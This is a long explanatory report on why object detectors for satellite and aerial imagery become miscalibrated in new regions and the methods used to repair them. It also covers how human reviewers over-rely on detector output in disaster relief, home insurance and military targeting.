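Confidence scores can stop matching accuracy when objects become rarer, even if the image tiles look the same. Suppose a test set has 1,000 tiles with a missile launcher and 1,000 without. The model gives a score of 0.9 to 100 tiles, of which 90 contain a launcher, so that score is perfectly calibrated. In a region where only 1% of tiles contain a launcher, there are 99,000 empty tiles for every 1,000 with launchers. The model still gives 0.9 to 90 tiles with launchers, but the number of empty tiles scored 0.9 rises from 10 to 990. Only 8.3% of the 1,080 tiles with that score contain a launcher, so the calibrated score would be about 0.08.

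The general rule is easiest to write with odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If *π* is the share of positive tiles in the test set and *π′* the share in the new region, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If half the tiles in the test set are positive, the last denominator is 1. The table shows what probability a calibrated score from such a set corresponds to when the share of positive tiles is different.

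| Score on the test set | 10% positive | 1% positive | 0.1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

A user who knows how common the objects are can correct the scores with this formula, but in a search, how common they are is usually what the user is trying to find out. If the user guesses 1% and the true rate is 0.1%, the formula turns a test-set score of 0.99 into 0.50 instead of 0.09. The formula also assumes that the empty tiles look like those in the test set, but a new region may have blue tarpaulins or farm machinery that the test set lacked.

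The effect can be severe in searches over wide areas. Suppose 100 targets are spread over a million tiles, one to a tile. A model finds 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the empty tiles. It flags 90 targets and about 1,000 empty tiles, so its precision is 8%, and about eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. The model may still be very useful, because an analyst can check about 1,090 tiles instead of a million and miss only 10 targets.

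Rarity also magnifies the effect of any change in the images. Suppose haze raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.5% and changes nothing else. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and empty tiles, precision would fall from 99.9% to 99.4%, which few people would notice. In the search, false alarms would rise to about 5,000 and precision would fall to 1.8%.

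## What retraining, local labels and shift detection can repair

Correcting a detector's scores for rarer objects requires labels from the new region, which take time and money to produce. Many researchers therefore look for repairs that need few or no local labels.

### Pretraining on satellite images

In *EarthShift* (2026), eight geospatial foundation models did 15–20% worse on average on unfamiliar data, even though the encoders of such models are pretrained on many regions, seasons and sensors in the hope that they will hold up better in new ones. Doerksen and Kerner tested the models on 11 tasks, pairing familiar test data with data from a different source, date, place or sensor. The models did worse regardless of their size, architecture or pretraining method. General-purpose vision models and networks trained only on labelled data were about as robust as the geospatial models.

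No geospatial model performed best under every kind of shift. After full fine-tuning, each of the top three ranked first on one or two of the five kinds.

Two models can be equally robust but differ in accuracy. Suppose pretraining raises a model's accuracy in familiar conditions from 0.70 to 0.80, and models with and without it both lose 20% of their accuracy in a new region. They then score 0.64 and 0.56 respectively, so the pretrained model is still the better choice, even though pretraining didn't reduce the proportional drop.

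*RSPDBench* (2026) criticises benchmarks of this kind because they usually change several factors at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a failure. This is a problem for an engineer deciding what to fix, but it matters less to a relief agency, whose next disaster will also differ from the last in several ways.

*PANGAEA* (2024) also found that geospatial models pretrained on satellite imagery do not consistently outperform ordinary supervised networks. Turkoglu and Aasen (2026), in *Are Earth Observation Foundation Models Really Foundation Models?*, tested crop classifiers across regions and found that pretraining gave inconsistent or marginal gains over starting from random weights.

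Some evidence does favour pretraining. *MMEarth-Bench* (Gordon, Belongie and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of pretrained models on five environmental tasks with data from around the world, and found that pretraining tends to improve robustness when labelled data are limited, as they are for many users. GLIP and Grounding DINO, which were pretrained on everyday images and text, lost the smallest share of their accuracy in nearly every RWDS test.

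Published scores are a poor guide to which geospatial encoder to choose. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,488 results from 152 papers. In 252 cases, at least two papers reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark, with the same measure and type of training. The scores differed by at least 5 points in 47 of those cases and by at least 10 points in 18, whereas repeated runs of a single setup typically vary by about 1 point. For example, two papers report mean IoUs of 30.1 and 62.2 for the encoder CROMA on mapping cashew plantations.

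Both CROMA figures may be correct, because the two teams may have attached different final parts to the encoder. The papers don't give enough detail to check. Half of the 252 cases differed by no more than 0.1 points, but some of these may agree only because authors copied one another's figures.

Corley and colleagues left out detection benchmarks because papers use "mAP" for both rotated and upright boxes, so the size of the problem for detectors is unknown. They also found that 94 of the 126 papers that named their pretraining data used a combination no other paper used, so readers can't tell whether a gain came from the model or its pretraining images. Earlier work by Corley's team suggests this matters. When they held image sizes and data constant, the advantage of geospatial models over ImageNet-pretrained ones shrank or vanished on common classification benchmarks. *Earth Embeddings*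 (2026) points to a new toolkit, TorchGeo-Bench, as one proposed way to run every model under the same conditions.

### Adapting a vehicle detector to Utah

An agency with a vehicle detector trained on images of New Zealand could adapt it to Utah by collecting unlabelled images of Utah and using one of several methods that make the detector's features similar in both places. It could also pay people to label whether each image contains a vehicle. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) compares these options with its own method, which combines the yes-or-no labels with generated images.

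They start with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and train it further on images from both places, with a different prompt for each. It can then produce new pictures that look like the Utah images, but a detector can't learn from these until they have boxes around the cars. They get the boxes from the generator's attention maps, which show how strongly each part of a picture is linked to the word "car". The maps are greyscale, so they carry less of the colour and texture that differ between the two places.

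The labelling then takes three steps. First, a detector trained on real New Zealand images draws boxes on generated New Zealand pictures. Second, another detector learns to find those boxes in the pictures' attention maps. Third, this second detector draws boxes on the attention maps of generated Utah pictures, and a classifier helps to settle doubtful boxes. This produces a labelled Utah training set without anyone having to draw boxes on Utah images by hand.

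Fang and colleagues created two of their three datasets, covering Selwyn in New Zealand and parts of Utah, and took the third from DOTA. All have a GSD of 12.5 centimetres. This table gives average precision on Utah at an IoU cutoff of 0.5.

| Detector | Method | Utah labels used | Trained on New Zealand | Trained on DOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | No adaptation | None | 53.1 | 52.5 |
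| Faster R-CNN | SIGMA | None | 36.2 | 34.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | TIA | None | 49.2 | 42.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Adaptive Teacher | None | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | OCUD | Yes or no | 63.1 | 65.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | H2FA R-CNN | Yes or no | 61.8 | 68.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Generated images | Yes or no | 69.3 | 75.5 |
| YOLOv5 | No adaptation | None | 63.2 | 57.6 |
| YOLOv5 | CycleGAN-Turbo | None | 56.0 | 60.8 |
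| YOLOv5 | SSDA-YOLO | None | 52.3 | 49.6 |
| YOLOv5 | Generated images | Yes or no | 68.8 | 68.5 |
| YOLOv8 | No adaptation | None | 62.9 | 71.4 |
| YOLOv8 | Generated images | Yes or no | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| ViTDet | No adaptation | None | 55.7 | 50.4 |
| ViTDet | Generated images | Yes or no | 72.0 | 67.1 |

The new method beat the unadapted detector in all eight comparisons, by 4 to 23 points. Open-vocabulary detectors scored far lower on the same Utah images, with GLIP at 8.7, OmDet-Turbo at 14.4 and OWLv2 at 17.9.

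Adapting without any labels made the detector worse in nine of ten comparisons, all except CycleGAN-Turbo on the detector trained on DOTA. This may happen because a method with no labels can make the features of two places match by pairing cars in one with sheds in the other. An agency that adapts a detector this way and has no labels to test it on could make it worse without knowing.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the yes-or-no labels, even without generated images. For Faster R-CNN trained on New Zealand imagery, the full method gained 16.2 points, while OCUD gained 10.0 from the same type of label. For DOTA, the full method gained 23.0 points and H2FA R-CNN gained 15.8. An agency without the staff to retrain an image generator could therefore get more than 60% of the gain from an older method.

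Fang and colleagues say yes-or-no labels are much easier to obtain than boxes. They may save less effort here than that suggests, because each image covers a square only 14 metres wide. In the Utah training set, the squares that contain vehicles have an average of 1.7 each (26,001 vehicles in 15,631 squares). Someone who has just spotted a car in such a small square could click on its centre with little extra effort, and the team's own full labels record only centres.

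The comparison doesn't include a detector trained on full Utah labels, so we can't tell how much of the performance lost in the move to a new place the method recovers. The ground sample distance (GSD) was also the same throughout, so the comparison doesn't test a change in GSD, which is one of the harder changes. The method has trouble where vehicles stand close together, because their attention maps merge, so it may help least in crowded car parks.

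### Higher accuracy with worse scores

Fang and colleagues' main results measure only average precision, but a detector can become more accurate in a new place while its confidence scores become less reliable. *Improving Single Domain-Generalized Object Detection* reports this for Faster R-CNN on artwork and street scenes, after adding blurred, noisy and otherwise altered copies of the training images. On rainy nights, mAP rose from 15.7 to 22.0, but the detection calibration error (D-ECE) also rose, from 31.5% to 33.0%. On clip art, mAP rose from 25.7 to 34.2 and D-ECE from 11.9% to 14.5%. Calibration got worse on six of the seven unfamiliar sets.

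Heavily altering an image can remove the evidence for an object, but the label stays the same, so ordinary training still rewards a high score for it. With an extra training step that makes the detector's outputs agree across versions of an image, D-ECE fell to 29.3% on rainy nights, below its starting value, and from 27.9% to 15.8% on clear nights. mAP rose further in both cases.

The increases in D-ECE before this fix were mostly 1 to 3 percentage points, which most users would accept for the extra accuracy. But any correction or threshold chosen for the old detector may not suit the retrained one.

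### Checking a hundred detections

A user can find out a good deal about a detector in a new place without retraining anything. Suppose someone draws a random sample of 100 boxes from its output there, looks at each one, and finds that 60 are right. The best estimate of precision is 60%. A standard way to get a 95% confidence interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

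Here *n* is the number of boxes checked, *p̂* is the share that were right, and *z* is 1.96. With 60 right out of 100, the interval runs from 50% to 69%. The table shows how the interval narrows as *n* grows if the share stays at 60%.

| Boxes checked | Right | 95% interval for precision |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 41–77% |
| 100 | 60 | 50–69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55–65% |
| 1,600 | 960 | 58–62% |

Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many boxes, but the first 100 are enough for many purposes. If those 100 boxes have a mean score of 0.85, the detector is overconfident by between 0.16 and 0.35, which sampling error can't plausibly explain. In the Air Force test, spending an afternoon checking 100 randomly chosen detections would have exposed the overconfidence.

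A hundred boxes are too few for a full calibration curve. With ten bins, each holds only ten boxes, and 6 right out of 10 is compatible with a precision from 31% to 83%. Expected calibration error (ECE) also comes out too high in small samples, because chance errors in different bins can't cancel. A perfectly calibrated detector would show an ECE of about 0.10 with ten boxes in each of ten evenly spaced bins. The overall signed gap between mean confidence and precision is safer to report from a small check.

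The formula assumes that the boxes are independent, but boxes from one image seldom are. They share the same haze and angle, and often the same car park. Suppose the 100 boxes come from only five images, 20 from each, and the correlation between boxes in an image is 0.2. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 100 boxes are equivalent to about 21 independent ones. Checking one box from each of 100 images, ideally spread over the whole region, is better.

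The person checking can also be wrong. Labels made from satellite images differed from those made from drone images for at least 29% of hurricane-hit buildings, so a precise interval around a doubtful label is less useful than it seems.

### Searching where the detector found nothing

Checking a detector's boxes, however many, doesn't show how many objects it missed. Two detectors could each find 600 vehicles and have 60 of 100 checked boxes correct, even if one missed 60 vehicles and the other missed 6,000. Estimating recall requires looking at places without boxes.

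Take a region of 10,000 image tiles. The detector draws one box in each of 1,000 tiles and leaves 9,000 empty, and the earlier check suggests that 600 of the boxes are right. Someone now searches a random 300 of the 9,000 empty tiles and finds a missed vehicle in 6 of them, or 2%. That implies about 180 missed vehicles, and a recall of 600 / (600 + 180), or 77%. The 95% interval for the 2% runs from 0.9% to 4.3%, so recall could be anywhere from about 61% to 88%. (This treats the 600 as exact and assumes that the tiles with boxes hide no further vehicles, so the real uncertainty is wider.)

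The method works poorly when objects are rare. In the earlier search for 100 targets in a million tiles, the model missed 10, which lay among roughly 999,000 unflagged tiles. A person who searched 1,000 of those tiles at random would have about a 1% chance of finding even one target. Searching more heavily among tiles that scored just below the threshold helps, as long as the estimate accounts for the uneven sampling. That still misses objects that the detector scored near zero. For those, the user needs target locations from another source, such as ground reports.

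### Alarms for unfamiliar images

Manual checks take time, and conditions can change between checks. Some researchers have therefore built software that monitors the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes, and flags images that differ from the training set.

*Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift detector called TARDIS. It needs a trained model, some of the training images and a batch of unlabelled images from wherever the model is now in use. TARDIS runs all the images through the model, records the activations at one layer, and uses them to group similar images into clusters, ignoring which of the two sets each image came from. If a large enough share of a cluster is training images, TARDIS labels every image in it familiar. Otherwise, it labels them all unfamiliar. A simple classifier then learns to predict these labels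 from the activations, and gives each later image a probability of being unfamiliar. TARDIS leaves the original model unchanged, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

The team tested this in 17 setups, using EuroSAT (satellite images of ten land types) and xBD, the disaster collection. AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher alarm score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing. FPR95 is the share of familiar images that the alarm flags by mistake when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, taking "unfamiliar" as the positive class, as TARDIS's own coding does. These are some of the results:

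| Training images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal flooding | US Midwest flooding | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Hurricane Matthew | Mexico earthquake | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Santa Rosa wildfire | Woolsey fire | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Western Europe | Eastern Europe | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Nine land types | Rivers | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Nine land types | Highways | 0.56 | 0.88 |

Large changes of place are easy to detect. The failure on highways probably occurs because the images show a thin road through fields or houses, which the model has learned from other classes. Clustering did not cause the failure, since a version trained with the true labels reached only 0.63.

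A shift detector with a middling score can raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 incoming images come from Eastern Europe and the other 900 come from the West, the familiar region. A shift detector with an FPR95 of 0.37 would flag 95 of the Eastern images and 333 of the Western ones, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be false.

A model can also perform well on unfamiliar images. The AUROC of 1.00 shows that this model processes American floods differently from Nepalese ones, but it doesn't measure how well the model maps buildings there. In RWDS, Grounding DINO did no worse when moved from the temperate zone to the dry one, though a shift detector could still have flagged the terrain as unfamiliar. TARDIS learns from a batch of images from the new place, so these results also don't show how it would respond to a later change, such as the first snow.

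Shift detection may still work with the rigid features that Lehmann and colleagues measured in overhead encoders. If cloud shifts all the features together, a classifier like the one in TARDIS could detect the change.

*Predicting out-of-domain performance under geographic distribution shifts* reports that certain measures of distance between two regions, based on encoder features of their images or locations, can indicate how well a model will transfer, without labels from the new region. If this holds for detectors, an agency could rank regions by how much they need checking by hand.

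Shift detectors also differ in whether they judge each image or a batch. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared both types of tool from three open-source libraries and found a trade-off between effectiveness and speed of response. Simple statistics show why one might expect this. Suppose haze raises the average alarm score by a fifth of the normal spread between images. In a single image, that change can't be distinguished from normal variation. Averaging over 400 independent images reduces the chance variation to a twentieth of the spread, so the change is four times as large as the noise. Batch detection therefore suits users who can wait for 400 images, such as a tax office, but not a rescue team on its first flight.

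### Declining to answer, or lowering the score

Detecting a shift is only useful if the warning leads to action. *SHRUG-FM* (Cohrs, Osika and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for geospatial foundation models that can flag a prediction or decline to give it. The system combines measures of how unfamiliar the image and its encoder features are with the uncertainty of the model trained for the task. In burn scar mapping, higher unfamiliarity scores went with lower performance under specific environmental conditions, though not all. The TARDIS results don't show this link between unfamiliarity and error, but the evidence from SHRUG-FM covers only one task.

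Comparing systems that decline unfamiliar images requires knowing how many images each one declines as well as how accurate it is on the rest. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 images right. If it declines 200 images and would have got 100 of those wrong, its accuracy on the other 800 rises to 87.5%. Staff who check the 200 declined images find 100 errors, compared with about 40 if they had checked 200 images at random. The system is therefore worth having, but it still misses half of all the errors. It will also tend to decline most often in the regions that its training data cover least.

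Instead of refusing, the software can lower the score. *Query2Uncertainty* does this for detectors of three-dimensional objects in street scenes. Instead of using one constant *T*, as in ordinary temperature scaling, the researchers estimate how densely the training objects fill the feature space around each new prediction, and let *T* depend on that:

$$T(\text{prediction}) = T\,\bigl[\,1+\gamma\tanh(s\,d)\,\bigr]$$

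In this formula, *d* measures how the density compares with that of familiar predictions, *s* is a learned sensitivity, and *γ* limits the size of the adjustment. The method gave better-calibrated scores than standard corrections on both familiar and shifted scenes, using either a camera or a laser scanner.

The limit *γ* keeps a bad density estimate from ruining a good score, but it also limits how much a bad score can be corrected. The excavator in the earlier example scored 0.83 for "truck". With *T* = 1 and *γ* = 0.5, even the most unfamiliar object can have its raw numbers divided by at most 1.5, which would lower that score only to 0.68. A flat correction of this kind can't turn a confident mistake into an output showing that the detector can't identify the object, and we can't tell from street scenes how well the density estimate would work on overhead images.

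### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from a labelled sample and produces a threshold with a guaranteed miss rate. Suppose people have marked 99 vehicles in images like those the detector will be used on. For each vehicle, an engineer notes the highest score of any box that matches it, or 0 if there is none, and takes the tenth-lowest of the 99 scores as the threshold. A new vehicle's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions among and around those 99. Ten of the positions lie below the threshold, so the chance of missing the vehicle is 10%. In general, for *n* marked objects and an acceptable miss rate *α*, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where

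$$k=\lfloor \alpha(n+1)\rfloor, \qquad P(\text{miss})=\frac{k}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

(This ignores ties.) The guarantee holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or the detector is poor. A variant widens boxes instead of lowering thresholds, so that they contain the whole object at a chosen rate. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* applies conformal methods to runways.

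The guarantee limits only the average share of vehicles missed. It does not limit false boxes, so a poor detector may need a threshold so low that the output is useless. If the detector draws no matching box at all for more than 10% of the marked vehicles, no threshold can meet the target. The 10% is an average over possible samples, and with a sample of 99 vehicles, the true miss rate at the chosen threshold will usually lie between about 5% and 17%. It is also an average over places, so a detector that misses 2.5% of vehicles in the countryside and 40% in towns meets the target if four-fifths of the vehicles are in the countryside.

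The certificate depends on the assumption that the new objects resemble the marked ones closely enough to be shuffled in among them, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. A change of sensor, place or weather breaks it. Suppose the threshold was set at the tenth-lowest score, 0.30, and 35% of familiar vehicles score below 0.45. If haze lowers every score by 0.15, those 35% fall below the threshold. The user still has a certificate for 10%, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the change. Taylor and colleagues' street detector failed in much the same way when they kept its clear-day threshold at night.

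Some versions give more weight to marked objects from images that resemble the new ones. That can restore the guarantee if the weights are right and the old images cover the new conditions, but no weighting of summer images can replace missing images of snow. The dependable repair is to mark a fresh sample in the new region and set the threshold again. People have to search the images for those objects, because a sample taken from the detector's own boxes would leave out everything it missed. If one tile in a hundred contains a vehicle, people have to search about 9,900 tiles to find 99 with vehicles to mark.

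## How people use the scores when a decision carries consequences

A check on fresh images may show that a detector's boxes are right 60% of the time in a new region, but someone still has to decide how to act on each detection. A search team would probably send a person to look, but an air force shouldn't drop a bomb, because the harm from each kind of mistake is different in the two cases.

### When a score is high enough to act on

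Let *p* be the chance that a detection is right, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *M* the cost of a miss, meaning a failure to act on a real object. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average and holding back costs *pM*, so acting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a wrongful action does nine times as much harm as a miss, the threshold for acting is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. Suppose a detector's predictions scored above 0.9 are right only 25% of the time, roughly as in the Air Force test. Counting a miss as 1 unit of harm, acting on such a prediction does 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 units of harm on average, 27 times the 0.25 units from holding back. A commander who believed the scores, which average 0.95, would expect 0.45 units of harm from acting and 0.95 from holding back. He would therefore expect acting to reduce harm by 0.5 units per detection, when it would actually increase harm by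 6.5 units on average.

An overconfident score leads to a wrong decision only when the score is above the decision threshold and the true chance that the detection is right is below it. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.05, so it is still correct to act on a detection that is 25% likely to be right, even if its score is much higher.

Most organisations can also ask a person to check a detection before they act on it or dismiss it. Suppose a check costs 0.2 units and always gives the right answer. With a threshold of 0.9, checking has the lowest expected cost when the detection's chance of being right is between 0.2 and about 0.98. A user who trusts the scores will therefore skip the check for detections scored above about 0.98, so the detector's most confident errors will go unchecked.

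Reviewers also make mistakes. Of 100 detections from the overconfident detector, 25 are right and 75 are wrong. A reviewer who approves 95% of the right ones and rejects 80% of the wrong ones approves about 24 right and 15 wrong, so 61% of the approved detections are right. To raise that share to 90%, the reviewer would have to reject about 96.5% of the wrong ones.

### Advice that contradicts a person's first answer

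People show automation bias when they rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion when they reject a machine they have good reason to trust. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tests for both in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and some of the aircraft's features were hidden. In most of those ten rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested for these conditions or as still in testing, but didn't show a numerical score.

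In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised that rate by less than 2 percentage points, while making the round harder raised it by about 4. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The estimate for the most knowledgeable group is based on few people, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 index of AI background.

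Switching isn't necessarily a mistake, because people who can barely do a task have good reason to listen to someone else. In practice, participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 aircraft right, and guessing would have given 2.5.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy, West Point, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The researchers suggest that military education may explain the gap. The cadets may also have been better at recognising aircraft, since they got 77% right in practice and the comparison group 52%. The analysis adjusts for those practice scores, but they come from only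 five rounds and so measure skill only roughly.

The same study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds in which it contradicted their answer. That figure is doubtful because it is based on 1,592 rounds for the public. If 702 people did five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 45% of them, they would have had only about 1,580 rounds with advice, whether or not it contradicted their answer. The count therefore seems to include people who kept a correct answer after the AI gave the same one, which isn't aversion. If so, the 8.3% and 18.2% probably understate how often people gave up a correct answer because of the AI, since they include rounds in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI.

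Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's description than the public did. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was "extensively tested" and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets' response was sensible, but the advice was random under both descriptions, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate. Overconfident scores can mislead careful users in the same way, and more easily than they mislead people who ignore the scores.

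People deferred far more often in a simulated drone campaign. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 participants a series of eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, with every image marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall which it had been. A humanoid robot gave an opinion chosen at random. It had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

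When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. They reversed their decision on whether to fire a missile in 61.9% of those cases.

In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare visible features with a guide, but in the drone task they could no longer see the evidence and had to rely on memory. Those who deferred to the robot had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. Holbrook and colleagues say they didn't design the task to imitate real targeting. It may still be a fair guide to what happens when an analyst can't get a better image, which is often the case with haze, steep angles or small objects.

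### What reviewers overlook

Reviewers can check a detection by looking inside its box, but to find a missed object they have to search the whole image. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) tested how much this difference matters in a simple visual search task. Each image had ten letters, and participants said whether one of them was a T with a perfectly centred bar. A simulated detector drew a box around the letter it had supposedly identified as that T, and the researchers varied its accuracy from 50% to 95%.

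Even an inaccurate detector helped people on the images where it was right. But as the detector became more accurate, people noticed fewer of its errors, although the researchers had warned them that the boxes could be wrong. They were much worse at noticing missed targets than false alarms. This fits an earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with ones of varying accuracy. When a detector that performs well in its original region is moved to a new one, reviewers may therefore have already stopped looking for its mistakes.

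People may also not slow down when a detector misses objects. *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, a 2024 study of people looking for sea creatures with the help of boxes, doubled the number of boxes by adding false ones at random places, which made people slower and less accurate. When half the correct boxes were removed instead, people again made more errors but spent about the same time on each image. The false boxes were probably easier to recognise as false than a real detector's, which tend to contain something that looks like the target.

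An imagery analyst with years of training may well catch errors that these volunteers would accept. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, all of which tested experts on tasks from their own work. Five of the nine used paid online participants with little at stake, and the studies that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker bias.

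In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment with 28 participants, reliance on AI advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when participants had to hurry, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The increase was modest, but even without time pressure, participants gave the AI's opinion about as much weight as their own.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested a tool that marks possible undersea threats. Operators used it, but it didn't improve their detection when they were alert. When tired, they became more confident in their false alarms, so asking a reviewer "are you sure?" late in a shift may not help much.

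Workload depends on the detector's precision as well as on staffing. Checking the roughly 1,090 flagged tiles in the earlier wide-area search would take about 6 hours at 20 seconds each and 36 hours at 2 minutes each. If haze multiplies the false alarms by five and nobody adds staff, reviewers have to spend less time on each tile even though a larger share of the flags are wrong.

None of these experiments showed professional analysts overhead images with a detector's own scores. Together, they suggest that review catches many false alarms when people have time and can inspect the evidence, but is a poor way to find missed objects.

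### Damaged buildings after a disaster

Software can grade the damage to thousands of buildings from drone or satellite images soon after a hurricane. Relief managers typically see a map with each building coloured by its grade, so they may never see a confidence score. Visiting an intact house wastes perhaps an hour, but people in a collapsed one may die if help comes an hour late. The threshold for a visit should therefore be low, and moderate overconfidence in the scores does little harm.

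If a town's crews can visit 200 houses a day and the map marks 3,000 as damaged, the order of the visits matters more than the score threshold for marking a house as damaged. Uncalibrated scores can still rank the houses well, though less reliably under cloud, as Lehmann's team found.

Crews discover a false alarm when they arrive at the house. Missed damage is harder to discover, because crews have no reason to visit a house that the map shows as intact. The residents have to report the damage themselves, perhaps without power or a phone signal. Sending a few crews to a random sample of "intact" houses would help estimate how many damaged houses the software missed.

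The same map becomes riskier if an agency later uses it to decide, without an inspection, who gets repair money, because a household falsely labeled "no damage" would lose its grant. Relying on the satellite labels in Manzini and colleagues' comparison would often lead to this mistake, because they showed milder damage than the drone labels. If a model were trained and tested on satellite labels, the agency could reject many households with serious damage even if the model's scores were perfectly calibrated, since the scores would only estimate what a person would see in the satellite image.

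### Home insurance decided from aerial photos

Many American insurers judge the condition of roofs using aerial photos and ratings that software derives from them. A poor rating can lead to an inspection, a higher premium or a refusal to renew the policy. The homeowner may see only a letter from the insurer, not the rating or score.

The insurer and the homeowner have different costs. In an invented example, wrongly dropping a customer with a sound roof costs the insurer $300 in lost profit, and keeping one with a bad roof costs it $1,000 in extra claims. The insurer then saves money by dropping a customer whenever the chance of a bad roof is above 300 / 1,300, or 0.23. If wrongful cancellation also costs the homeowner $2,000 in higher premiums elsewhere, the threshold that counts both sides' costs is 2,300 / 3,300, or 0.70. At a 50% chance of a bad roof, dropping the customer saves the insurer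 money but increases the combined loss. Perfect calibration would not fix this, because the homeowner bears most of the cost of a false alarm.

An insurer may not learn that it was wrong to drop a house with a sound roof, because it never sees the later years without claims that would have shown the mistake. It does see claims from houses with bad roofs that it failed to drop, so its records give it much more reason to lower its threshold for dropping houses than to raise it.

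A homeowner can often correct an error easily with a recent photo or a roofer's invoice, which may show whether a dark patch is rot, a stain or a tree's shadow, or whether the aerial photo is older than the roof. This only works if the insurer shows the homeowner the aerial photo and its date before the policy ends. French pool owners have more protection because an official looks at each suspected pool before the tax office acts.

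### Military targeting

A detection score estimates whether an object is a vehicle, but the *p* in the cost rule is the chance that attacking the object is right, which also depends on who is inside and who is nearby.

According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during a 2019 US raid near the Syrian village of Barisha, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and badly injured a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's detection of a vehicle was correct, so if Barakat's account is true, even a perfectly calibrated vehicle score would not have prevented the strike.

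The military doesn't publish what score a Maven detection needs before an operator sees it, and investigators may be unable to trace an error to the software. In February 2024, a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official had said that Maven helped identify that night's targets, which numbered more than 85. But when Airwars asked about his death for *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), US Central Command first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI, then that it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those the official had described.

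Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, has reviewed hundreds of US military assessments of such incidents and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. Without that information, the military can't use strike outcomes to check whether high-scoring detections were right. Al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence but, according to his brother, no compensation.

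The military justifies these systems mainly by their speed. Kahn and colleagues cite a US Army unit in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System, which combines Maven's detections with other data, performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The time saved could go into checking targets more carefully or into striking more of them. A former head of the agency that runs Maven said the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people divided the work of approving them all, they would have 72 seconds for each decision.

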